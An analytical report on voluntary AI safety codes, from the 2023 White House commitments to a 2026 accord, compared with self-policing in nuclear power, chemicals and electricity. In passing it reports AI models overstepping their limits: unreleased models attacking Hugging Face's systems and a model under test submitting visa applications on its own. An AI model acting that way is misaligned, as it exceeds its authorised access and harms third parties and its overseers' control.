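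Lawmakers can also adopt a code's wording once companies have shown they can comply with it. A company that already publishes a safety policy will struggle to argue that publishing one is impractical. The EU's Code of Practice and California's AI safety law both drew on practices that some developers had taken up voluntarily. But a code can also delay legislation by making it look unnecessary, and a company may sign for that reason.

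### The codes of 2023 and 2024

On July 21, 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to the Biden White House. They promised to test models before release, partly with outside experts, and to share information about risks with one another and with governments. They also promised to protect unreleased model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) from theft, encourage outsiders to report flaws, and develop ways to mark AI-generated sound and images. Finally, they agreed to publish their models' abilities and limits, study the risks to society, and build systems that help with problems such as disease and climate change. Adobe, IBM, Nvidia and five other companies made similar promises that September, according to The Verge's *More companies commit to the White House AI safety accord*. Apple joined in 2024, bringing the total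 to 16.

It was hard to say what would count as breaking most of these 2023 commitments, and they gave nobody the power to investigate or punish a breach. The companies promised to invest in security and to prioritize research, but they named no amounts or dates. Most of the promises applied only to models more powerful than those already on the market. The companies meant the commitments to last until regulation on the same subjects replaced them. In October 2023, an order by President Biden turned part of the promise on testing into a legal duty to report results to the government, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

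The G7 governments published their own code on October 30, 2023, as part of the Hiroshima process. It lists eleven actions for developers of advanced AI, from assessing risks to protecting personal data, and leaves each country free to apply them in its own way. Companies did not have to sign anything. In 2025 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries, began publishing companies' own accounts of how they follow the code. Twenty organizations took part in the first round. The OECD does not grade these accounts, so they are unlikely to reveal a breach unless a company reports its own.

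Sixteen companies, including xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu, promised more in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Four others joined later. Each company promised to define the point at which a model's risks would become intolerable, to explain how it would keep the risks below that point, and not to develop or release the model if it could not. Each also promised to publish this policy by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

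This deadline made it easy to see which signatories had failed to publish a safety policy. In March 2025 the evaluation group METR counted 12 companies with published policies. Mistral, a French developer, and Zhipu were among the signatories without one. xAI had published only a draft, which it promised to finish within three months. It missed that date as well and published the final version in August. Campaigners and reporters noticed the delay, but xAI lost no formal standing, and Elon Musk signed the next White House code on its behalf in 2026.

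The promises without a deadline were harder to enforce, even through public embarrassment. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a first safety report about three weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitment to be open about its tests. Google had described the March release as experimental and said it was honoring its commitments. Both readings of the commitment were defensible, and nobody had the authority to decide between them.

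The Seoul commitments also did little to create a common baseline. Each signatory had to have a policy but chose its own thresholds, so a company that set them high enough could comply without changing its practices. The policies were still useful because outsiders could compare them and see which companies had been vague.

### How well companies kept their promises

Jennifer Wang and colleagues tried to measure compliance with the 2023 commitments in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). They turned the eight commitments into a detailed scoring scheme and graded all 16 companies on what each had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

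A company that scored zero may still have had good security for its weights and kept quiet about it, perhaps to avoid helping thieves. The study therefore measures disclosure better than conduct, and Wang and colleagues recommend that companies which make public commitments also publish how they are meeting them. For a rival in an assurance problem, though, silence is nearly as bad as a breach, because the rival can't tell a careful but secretive company from a careless one, and neither will persuade it to slow down.

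Other assessments suggest that disclosure did not improve steadily as more companies signed codes. The average score in the Stanford-led Foundation Model Transparency Index fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in late 2025, though changes to the questions and the group of companies may explain part of the fall. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI regulation, graded eight developers on safety in December 2025 and gave none more than a C+. Its panel judged a much wider range of conduct than the 2023 commitments covered, so a low grade does not mean that a company broke a promise.

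### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the latest American code, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, on September 29, 2026. The same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The six companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). They include all five developers named in the San Francisco lawsuit, since xAI is part of SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon, which signed earlier codes in 2023 and in Seoul, did not sign this one.

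The signatories say each company is responsible for "developing its own technology safely", and they agree to four layers of controls and audits. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes much of the text. The first layer consists of internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and its alignment, meaning whether it pursues the aims its developers intend. These controls should cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". In the second layer, an internal team checks that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems. In the third, an external auditor or evaluator independently assesses the controls. The fourth is an independent committee of the board of directors, which oversees the whole process and receives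 reports from everyone else.

Large companies already guard against accounting fraud in much the same way. The Accord improves on the 2023 commitments because its controls apply during training as well as after release, so they cover unreleased models like those that attacked Hugging Face. Its promise about hacking also commits signatories to a result, so a signatory has clearly broken it if its model breaks into another company's computers. It was unclear how little spending on security would have broken the 2023 commitments.

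The other three layers are weak in what they check. The internal team and the outside auditor both have to establish whether the controls are "operating as intended", but the company decides what it intends. Suppose a developer's only control is a weekly search of its logs for a few suspicious commands. An auditor could truthfully confirm that the search takes place every week and works as designed, even though the model might still be dangerous.

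A shared standard for the controls would close much of this gap. The six companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, and accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Until they agree on standards, the Accord is mainly a commitment to have a system of controls, much as the Seoul commitments were a commitment to have a policy.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a "giant loophole" in the question of who audits the auditors. Desai runs an assessment firm that sells accredited AI audits and would probably gain from stricter rules about who may carry them out. The concern is still reasonable, because each company picks its own auditor, and the third layer requires auditors to be independent but not to hold any particular qualification.

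People at the signing disagreed about what the Accord had achieved. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, treated it as finished. The Accord will have replaced legislation if Sacks's view prevails, but it may become the first draft of a law if Amodei's does.

### What the companies have done since

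The Accord contained no dates, and for two months most of the visible activity came from the government. In early October, Trump set up a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) names the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, as its other leader.

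The task force's first action was to tell AI companies to report any rogue behavior by their products and fix it immediately. It issued the instruction because an Anthropic model under test had submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman (Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). The task force warned that a failure to take responsibility "will not be tolerated" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). This warning is firmer than anything in the Accord's four layers, and the instruction adds a duty to report incidents, which those layers lack.

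On December 3 the task force met the six companies, and they agreed on the first deadlines. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them from the White House's statement:

| Layer | Next step | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Announce a roadmap and timeline | December 31, 2026 |
| Internal controls | Have minimum internal standards in place | January 31, 2027 |
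| Internal team | Form the team | December 31, 2026 |
| External auditor | Hire the auditor | December 31, 2026 |
| Board committee | Aim to meet and review compliance | January 31, 2027 |

None of these dates had arrived by early December, so it was too soon to judge compliance. The deadlines are still an improvement, because Seoul showed that outsiders can easily spot a missed date. But most of the steps are easy to take. A company can hire an auditor without giving it access to anything important, and, as Stan points out, the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

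The steps also come in a slightly odd order, since a company has to hire its auditor a month before it needs to have any minimum standards for the auditor to check. The board committee may meet on the day those standards are due, when it would have plans to review but hardly any results. The companies promised only to "aim" for that meeting, according to the wording quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The White House's phrase "minimum internal standards" also leaves open whether the six companies will share one minimum or each set its own.

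### What the signatories know about each other

Each signatory now knows that its five partners have accepted the same list of controls. By January it should also know which of them have announced a roadmap, but it will not know whether their controls work. The internal team and the auditor report to the company's own board committee, and none of the four layers requires a company to publish the findings or show them to the other five. So evidence that could raise a rival's confidence from 60% to 70% may soon exist without the rival being able to see it.

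The signatures themselves are weak evidence that the companies take safety seriously. The executives signed at the White House, beside the president and in front of one another, where a refusal would have been conspicuous. The terms also required little of a careless company, so nearly any developer would have signed. If the Accord had required companies to publish their audits, they would have been more likely to refuse, and a signature would therefore have been more informative.

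The regular meetings may be more useful. People who have to agree on a standard for isolating test environments will find out how their counterparts do it and which companies resist the stricter versions. The government may learn more through the incident reports it asked for in October, and it could pass on enough to reassure each company about the others. The companies have not said how often they will meet or whether they will publish the standards they agree on.

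Companies learn nothing about their rivals' schedules from these codes, and none of the four layers limits how fast a company may train or release a model. Basu sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and *police yourselves*." A developer that wants to spend another month on testing therefore has no more reason than before to expect its competitors to wait.

### What a breach would cost

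Mascellino reports that Trump called the Accord "morally binding", and NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that he praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". The Accord creates no regulatory requirement, and a company that breaks it faces no fine. A moral obligation still has some force if the company cares about the people who might disapprove. Here they include the president, whose administration had already asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6.

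But presidential disapproval is an erratic penalty, because it depends on who is in favor at the time as well as on what a company has done. Basu describes Amodei as a "bogeyman" to Trump's supporters, so Anthropic might be punished more harshly for a lapse than a company on better terms with the president. A company that expects its connections to protect it has little reason to fear his disapproval, and its rivals have little reason to trust that the threat of it will keep the company to its commitments.

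Existing law might add a more dependable penalty for breaking the Accord. The FTC can sue companies that deceive consumers, so it could sue a company that advertised its compliance with the Accord while ignoring it. Investors can also sue publicly traded companies that misdescribe their controls. Both risks apply to false statements, though, so a company can reduce them by saying less, which would make the problem of disclosure worse.

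The board committee could make individual directors more careful, even though the Accord itself sets no penalties for them. Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where shareholders can sue directors who knowingly ignore warnings about serious risks to the business. Such cases are hard to win, partly because directors can often reply that no warning reached them. A director on a committee that receives the auditors' reports would find this harder to argue.

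The remaining deterrent to breaking the Accord is the prospect of stricter rules. The White House's AI task force adopted its charter on October 15 and has 120 days to work out how the government should handle AI, according to Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*. That period ends in mid-February 2027, about two weeks after the last of the Accord's deadlines, so officials will be deciding whether self-policing is enough just as any missed deadlines come to pass. But a new law would bind all six signatories, including those that had kept their word, so a company that broke the Accord would keep the whole advantage of moving faster while sharing the burden of regulation with the others.

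## Industry bodies that police their members: nuclear power, chemicals and electricity

Under the White House Accord, each AI company polices itself, whereas firms in some older industries have tried policing one another. American nuclear operators inspect and grade each other's plants. Chemical makers adopted a common code, but until 2005 each company reported on its own compliance. Electric utilities followed voluntary rules for keeping the grid stable until a huge blackout in 2003 led Congress to make the rules compulsory.

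### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

In March 1979 part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The accident turned the public and regulators against every nuclear operator in the country, however careful. In *Hostages of Each Other*, Rees describes how the operators realized that their fortunes depended on the worst-run plant. Before the accident each had behaved like an "island unto itself". By December 1979 they had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to raise standards at every plant.

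Rivals might pay to police each other because an accident at one firm can hurt them all. Suppose an accident at any one of five firms would cost each of them $10 billion, because the public blames the whole industry. A $300 million precaution would cut one firm's chance of an accident by two percentage points. That would save the firm only $200 million on average, so it would not take the precaution on its own. But the precaution would also save the other four firms $800 million between them. If all five took it, each would spend $300 million and save $1 billion on average. Each firm therefore has a reason to skip the precaution, but also a reason to pay for inspectors who make the others take it.

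The US commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill studied INPO as a possible model for oil companies. According to its account in *Changing Business as Usual* (2011), a team of about 20 inspects each site every two years. A third work for INPO permanently, a third are on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest come from other utilities for that one inspection. The team spends two weeks studying data from the site, two weeks at the plant, and one or two more writing and reviewing the report. They watch operators handle simulated emergencies and examine maintenance, training and the way staff correct mistakes. INPO avoids checklists because it does not want plants to just tick boxes.

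Each site gets a grade from 1 (the best) to 5. Once a year, INPO's president gathers the utilities' chief executives (26 of them in 2011) in a private room and tells them every site's grade. An executive whose plant has a 4 must explain the grade on the spot. A 5 triggers a shutdown, but INPO had not given one since the late 1980s. About 40% of sites earned a 1, and INPO congratulates only those sites at the dinner.

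Michael Morris, who chaired the utility American Electric Power, thought involving chief executives was the key to INPO's success. He always knew what was going on at the company's two nuclear reactors but knew less about two of its coal units, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010).

The grades also affect what a plant pays for insurance. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual owned by its policyholders, covers damage to their plants and the cost of interruptions, and charges less for plants with good grades. A utility that left INPO would have to show NEIL that it had arranged equally good oversight, which none had tried to do by 2011, and would probably lose its cover.

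The best-known test of INPO's power suggests that federal authority helped make it work, although Claims Journal reported that neither federal authority nor costly penalties were the reason. In December 1984 INPO's inspectors began reporting serious problems at Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania nuclear plant where employees slept on the job. INPO responded with more inspections, meetings and letters, but the plant's owner, Philadelphia Electric, did not do enough to satisfy the inspectors. In 1987 the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), ordered the plant to shut down. INPO then convened a panel of industry executives, who condemned the owner's recovery plan, and several of the company's top executives lost their jobs. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) describes INPO as having engineered the dismissals by leaking damaging information to the NRC. Peer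 pressure removed the executives only after it had failed for more than two years and the NRC had closed the plant.

American plants became safer by the usual measures. *Changing Business as Usual* reports far fewer automatic emergency shutdowns and a sixfold fall in "collective radiation accident rates" since the 1980s. INPO probably contributed, but it is hard to say how much, because every American operator joined, leaving no non-members for comparison, and the NRC also tightened its own rules after the accident.

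INPO's inspections have also missed serious problems. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten through the steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. Neither INPO nor the NRC had caught the damage. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a watchdog group, has accused both bodies of inspecting some plants too gently, and has asked whether inspectors paid by the industry can be impartial. Outsiders can't easily tell, because INPO keeps its grades secret.

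### Nuclear plants in competitive markets

The utilities that founded INPO hardly competed with one another. Most served their own regions, at prices that state regulators set to cover their costs. From the late 1990s, utilities transferred about half of US reactors to companies that sold power at market prices, and some critics feared that the new owners would cut corners on safety. This change makes the industry a useful test of whether commercial pressure lowers safety.

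Hausman (2013), in *Essays in Energy and Environmental Economics*, compared changes in safety at nuclear plants that moved to market prices with changes over the same period at plants that stayed under price regulation. The move reduced unplanned power changes, which can be a sign of a malfunction, by an estimated 17%. It also reduced fires by an estimated 46%, serious enforcement actions by 35% and workers' collective exposure to radiation by 25%. The estimates are imprecise because the events are rare, but they make even a moderate increase in unsafe events unlikely. The plants that moved to market prices had also begun to generate more electricity, which gave accidents more opportunity to happen.

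The improvement may have been smaller than this. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, repeated the analysis of unplanned events after correcting what they considered errors in the data and methods. They found a much weaker effect, which was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019) responded to their criticisms in *Comment*. Neither side found that competition made the plants more dangerous.

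Hausman (2014) offers a convincing explanation. A nuclear plant costs little to run once it is built, so its owner loses a lot of money each day it stands idle. Safety problems lead to idle days, partly because the NRC can close a plant it considers unsafe. Hausman warns that the result might not hold under a weaker regulator, or at a plant that was about to close and so had little future income to protect.

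So competition need not undermine safety where an unsafe product earns nothing. But an AI company can usually go on selling a model with serious flaws, and may earn more by releasing it early. Nuclear owners also were not racing to launch new products, because they ran reactors of known designs and none could take the market by building a better one six months before the others.

### Chemicals after Bhopal

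In December 1984 gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favorable view of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, and most people did not distinguish one company from another. Canadian firms started a program called Responsible Care in 1985. The main American trade body, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, adopted its own version in October 1989 and made participation a condition of membership.

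The American program had six codes with over 100 management practices, but set no targets for results. For example, a company had to keep reducing its waste, and could do so by redesigning a factory or by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year and its chief executive signed the form, but nobody from outside had to check it. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000), the first major test of the program, quotes a board member who described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel persistent offenders, but had not expelled anyone by the time the paper was published.

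King and Lenox used the reports of toxic emissions that American factories have to file with the government. Their data covered 3,606 facilities and about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Only 130 of the firms took part in Responsible Care in 1990, but they were large and owned about a third of the facilities. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, since a pound of arsenic does far more harm than a pound of rubbing alcohol. They then compared each facility's emissions with the amount they would expect from a facility of the same size in the same industry.

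Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members, so membership was a slightly bad sign about a company's emissions, when signing a code should be a good one. Members also improved more slowly than nonmembers relative to others in their lines of business. That difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, but this method relies only on the few firms that joined or left during the period. Their evidence that the program failed to speed up improvement is stronger than their evidence that it slowed it.

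The industry as a whole improved faster after 1990, but nearly all of the acceleration came from nonmembers. King and Lenox suggest that the program may have drawn the attention of campaigners and other outsiders to nonmembers. If so, the code protected its members from pressure that would have helped them improve.

Later research covering 3,278 plants and 1,759 firms between 1988 and 2001 found a similar result for pollution. Dirtier companies are more likely to join, so a simple comparison of members and non-members could make the program look responsible for problems that members already had. To avoid this, the researchers predicted membership from other facts, such as the characteristics of a company's other plants. They estimated that participation raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the program. Pollution across all the plants was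 falling by about 4% a year, so the increase is equivalent to losing roughly four years of progress.

The results for accidents were much better. A similar analysis of 2,963 plants over the same years found that participation prevented about three accidents per 100 plants each year, a reduction of 69%. A simpler method, which matched members' plants with similar plants outside the program, gave a reduction of only 0.66 per 100. Both methods found a benefit, but its size is very uncertain.

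One plausible reason the program reduced accidents but not pollution is that members had much more self-interest in following the safety codes than the one on pollution. An explosion makes the news, hurts the company that caused it and reminds the public of Bhopal, whereas few people notice somewhat higher emissions.

From 2005 the association required members to get certification from an outside auditor, the obvious remedy for weak self-assessment, but this seems to have made little difference. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, studied 1,136 facilities from 1996 to 2010 and found no significant change in the likelihood or severity of accidents. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019) covers emissions from 821 plants over the same years and reports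 no discernible effect on average. Certification may have had modest benefits that these methods could not detect. But the auditors mainly certified that a company had a working management system, and a company can have one while setting itself low targets. The auditors that AI companies promised to hire under the Accord could have the same problem.

The trade body, now called the American Chemistry Council, points to its members' falling injury rates. BIC Magazine's *Responsible Care companies deliver third consecutive year of record low employee safety* reports the council's announcement of a third record year. But injury rates are a poor guide to the risk of a disaster. BP reported that its injury and spill rates had fallen by about 75% between 1999 and 2009. In that period an explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 people, and the Deepwater Horizon blowout followed in 2010. Investigators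 found that BP had concentrated on slips, sprains and other everyday accidents and neglected the hazards that could destroy a plant. An AI developer could make a similar mistake by counting a chatbot's wrong answers while overlooking rarer and more dangerous failures.

### Electricity before and after 2003

A blackout across the northeastern United States and Ontario in 1965 led electric utilities to found the body now called the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC). It wrote rules on matters such as how much spare capacity to hold and when to warn neighboring systems of trouble. Utilities had a strong common interest in following these rules, because a failure in one company's network can spread to the next within seconds. But a company that spent less on maintenance kept all the savings and shared the risk with its neighbors, and NERC could not fine it.

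On August 14, 2003, power lines belonging to FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, sagged into trees that the company had failed to trim. Its alarm software had stopped working, so its operators did not realize how much trouble they were in. The failure spread and cut off power to about 50 million people. American and Canadian investigators found that FirstEnergy had broken several of NERC's voluntary rules. It had not returned its system to a safe state within 30 minutes of losing a major line, for instance, and had not warned its neighbors. (FirstEnergy also owned Davis-Besse, the nuclear plant with the corroded lid, which was still closed that day.)

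The investigators' main recommendation was to make the rules compulsory, and Congress did so in 2005. The industry still drafts the standards and votes on them through NERC, but they take effect only if the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them. FERC can send a standard back or order NERC to write one on a neglected subject. NERC and its regional partners audit companies and can fine them, subject to FERC's review. The first compulsory standards took effect in June 2007, with penalties of up to $1 million a day for each violation. In 2009, Florida Power & Light agreed to pay $25 million over a 2008 blackout.

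It is hard to measure how much the law has helped because it bound all the major American grid companies at once, leaving no exempt companies for comparison. The country has not had another blackout on the scale of 2003, but such blackouts were rare before. The history is better evidence about voluntary rules. The industry had written down the precautions that mattered, and its members depended on one another physically as well as for their reputations, yet a large company still neglected those precautions.

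### Which conditions hold among AI developers

These industries differed in several ways that probably affected how well their members could police one another.

| Condition | Nuclear power | Chemicals | Electricity grid | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One firm's failure hurts the others | Yes | Yes | Yes, through the wires | Partly |
| Few members | 26 utilities in 2011 | 130 to 160 firms | Over 1,000 organizations | Six signatories of the Accord |
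| Little direct competition | At first | No | Mostly | No |
| Peers can judge performance | Yes | Partly | Mostly | Poorly |
| The state can step in | Yes | Not to enforce the code | Since 2007 | In part |

Trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that the public considers untrustworthy or inherently unsafe, according to Nash, who surveyed such codes. AI is now such an industry. Trout expects that an AI equivalent of Three Mile Island would damage every developer, and the San Francisco lawsuit against five of them suggests that some people already see them as a group. But an AI company can gain from a rival's disgrace by taking its customers, which a nuclear utility in another state could not do. Blame can also fall on one company, as when California sued only OpenAI after the attack on Hugging Face.

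There are few AI developers, which makes it easier to notice who is shirking but does not guarantee that self-policing will work. In 2004 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) set up a voluntary program that let the biggest investment banks assess their own risks. Only a handful of banks took part. Bear Stearns nearly collapsed in March 2008, and that September the SEC's chairman ended the program and called it "fundamentally flawed".

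Direct competition is the most serious obstacle to an AI version of INPO. A third of INPO's inspectors come from other utilities just for the visit, and they take good ideas home. An engineer from Google who spent two weeks inside OpenAI would learn things worth billions of dollars. Michael Bromwich, who headed the federal agency in charge of offshore drilling after the 2010 spill, raised a milder version of this concern about copying INPO for oil companies, because drilling technology varied more than reactors did. Permanent inspectors would reduce the problem because they would have no other employer to go back to. The grades could still cause trouble, since a developer might welcome a poor grade for a competitor and its executives on the governing board might push for one, whereas nuclear executives had more reason to lend a struggling plant some staff.

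AI inspectors would also find it harder to know what deserves a 1. People who have run reactors for 20 years can recognize a well-run control room, and the country has only a few reactor designs, but nobody has run frontier models for that long. OpenAI has acknowledged that it has no definitive way to measure one of the abilities its safety rules depend on. Inspectors could still grade some things with confidence, such as how well a company isolates its test environments, how quickly it investigates incidents and whether staff who raise concerns get an answer.

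AI developers could cooperate despite distrusting each other, as nuclear operators, who were not close either, did when Three Mile Island forced them to. Government pressure might bring AI developers together without waiting for a similar accident. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King argues that effective programs rely on impartial checks and on either the threat of regulation or pressure from campaigners. The White House's AI task force supplies some of that threat. But no American agency licenses AI developers as the NRC licenses reactors, so an AI version of INPO would have less certain government support if a member ignored its warnings, as Peach Bottom's operator did.

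### A mutual insurer for AI

Trout proposes creating some of the missing conditions by law. The few frontier AI companies would have to insure themselves against specific catastrophes, such as an AI system disabling critical infrastructure or helping someone build a biological weapon. Each company would need at least about $2 billion of cover from a financially strong insurer. The insurer could not be a captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent company, because a captive would have no reason to challenge its parent's decisions.

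Trout expects ordinary insurers to refuse to provide much more than $500 million of cover for such unfamiliar risks. The government would therefore encourage developers to form a mutual like NEIL, and threaten to make the insurance industry set up a more expensive joint scheme if the developers did not. The mutual would inspect its members, borrow their engineers and pay for safety research that no company would fund alone. It would in effect be an AI version of INPO that developers could not refuse to join.

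The premiums would probably do little to change developers' behavior. Insurers told Trout that they might charge 6% to 10% of the insured amount for a few hundred million dollars of cover. At 10%, a $2 billion policy would cost $200 million a year, which is small for companies preparing to go public at valuations above a trillion dollars. The insurer's power would come from the conditions it attached to cover. If developers could not legally operate without cover, and the mutual refused to cover companies with poorly isolated test environments, those companies would have to improve the isolation.

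A mutual gives each member a direct stake in its rivals' conduct. With six equal members, a $2 billion claim would cost each about $333 million. But a careless member would also pay only a sixth of a claim it caused. Without good inspections and higher premiums for riskier companies, the mutual could make its members less careful than if each paid for its own accidents.

The nuclear precedent is weaker than it looks. NEIL covers losses to plant owners, who already want to avoid them, whereas an AI mutual would mostly cover harm to other people. Before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, operators already had liability insurance from the investor-owned American Nuclear Insurers, and a 1975 law made them all share the cost of a very large accident, but neither arrangement led them to police one another. Trout concedes this about American Nuclear Insurers and takes it as evidence that mutuals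 work better. But operators could equally have started policing one another because the accident frightened them, with a tougher NRC adding pressure.

Pricing would be difficult too. Trout finds that insurers cope fairly well with dangers they have thought about, even when they have little data, but badly with unexpected ones, like the attacks of September 11 or the long business closures of 2020. AI may well produce more of these. An insurer also has no financial reason to prevent damage beyond the limit of its policy, so $2 billion of cover would do little to prevent the other $98 billion of damage in a $100 billion disaster. Trout works for an AI insurance company, which did not fund the research but could benefit if governments regulated AI through insurance.

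Trout also argues that a joint body would help even if developers were not greedy. If five well-meaning developers each have a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that a dangerous model is safe to release, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of them releases it is about 23%. Requiring three of the five to agree before a release would cut that to about 0.1%. Real developers use similar tests and would often make the same mistake, so the benefit would be smaller, but pooling their judgement would still catch some errors that a single company would miss. The Frontier Model Forum, a safety body that several leading developers founded in 2023, lets them share information, but in Trout's view it is still very far from resembling INPO.

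### A standards body with a regulator above it

Brookings' *With AI, we need both competition and safety* (2024) takes electricity as one of its models. It proposes that AI companies and civil society groups draft safety standards under government supervision, and that regulators check compliance and punish violations. Finance has a similar arrangement, in which an industry body writes rules for brokers and the SEC oversees that body. The signatories of the Accord have agreed to set standards together, but they lack the other part of such a system, an agency with legal power to reject weak standards and enforce good ones.

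This design suits an industry whose companies employ most of the experts. The government rarely pays enough to attract them, while INPO can match industry salaries. But whoever drafts the standards should be separate from the industry's lobbyists. The oil spill commission insisted on this because the American Petroleum Institute had a long record of opposing stricter rules. The institute still set up the industry's new safety center within its own organization.

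The electricity industry also shows how slow the process can be. In February 2011 cold weather shut down power stations in Texas. Federal investigators recommended that owners protect their equipment against freezing, and NERC issued voluntary guidance. Ten years later another freeze cut off power to more than four million Texas homes and businesses and killed over 200 people. The first compulsory national standards on preparing power stations for cold weather took effect in 2023, twelve years after the 2011 freeze. Frontier models change several times a year, so an AI regulator would need the power to impose temporary rules while the industry was still drafting its own.

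## Agreements to slow down if rivals do the same

INPO, the chemical makers' association and NERC all set standards for how their members operate, but none limits how fast members may develop something new. An AI developer that would accept such a limit, but fears falling behind, can promise to slow down if its rivals verifiably do the same.

The condition protects a firm from being the only careful one, because the firm can go back to rushing once it learns that a rival has cheated. The sooner it learns, the better this works. Suppose that two careful firms earn 3 each, two rushing firms earn 2 each and a lone rusher earns 4, as in a prisoner's dilemma. A firm that cheats by rushing alone for a fraction L of the race, until its rival notices and rushes too, earns 4L + 2(1 − L), or 2 + 2L. This is less than the 3 it would earn by staying careful as long as L is below one-half. Conditional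 promises can therefore hold without fines if firms catch cheats in the first half of the race. They would have to catch them much sooner if a short head start were enough to win.

Two firms that each promise to slow down if the other does can also both keep rushing. Neither breaks its promise by waiting for the other, so one firm has to go first or both have to agree on a date. The problem gets worse with more rivals. If a firm is 90% sure that each of four rivals will slow down, and they decide independently, it can be only about 66% sure that all four will, just below the two-thirds that a firm needed in the assurance problem.

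### What OpenAI and Anthropic have promised

A company that ties its precautions to its rivals' behavior can end up loosening them as well as tightening them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, revised in April 2025, sets the company's rules for models with dangerous abilities. It requires safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm before OpenAI releases a model with "High" capability in an area such as AI self-improvement. For "Critical" capability, it requires such safeguards during development too.

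OpenAI may adjust these requirements if another developer produces a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. Before doing so, it must rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to support its claim that they are. The clause still seems to apply, since OpenAI (2026) described the framework in May as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

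The reasoning is that one company's safeguards prevent little harm if people can get the same dangerous help elsewhere. But every other developer could reason the same way. Suppose three companies' safeguards rate 9, 7 and 3 out of 10. Once the third company releases its model, the other two could both drop to 4 and still have stronger safeguards than the third. The condition about overall risk should prevent this, but OpenAI judges for itself whether the condition is met, and several companies could each make a change that looks too small to matter on its own.

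In earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause if it could not keep the risk from its own models acceptable, whatever its competitors did. It dropped this promise on February 24, 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in "unilateral commitments" if "competitors are blazing ahead". The company argues that if a careful developer pauses alone, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace.

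The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. It also contains three promises that depend on competitors:

| What Anthropic has evidence of | What it promises |
|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or is about to, and no competitor will have one soon | To delay development and release as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead |
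| Every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk | To match or exceed those competitors' overall protection, and delay as needed until it can |
| A competitor has a much better precaution that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

"Highly capable" is a demanding standard. Anthropic considers it met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automated research has plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress.

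Neither of Anthropic's promises to delay covers a close race against a careless rival, because Anthropic would have no clear lead and not all its competitors would be careful. The company says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but it has not promised to. One careless developer could therefore release Anthropic from its promise to match careful competitors and give OpenAI grounds to relax its safeguards.

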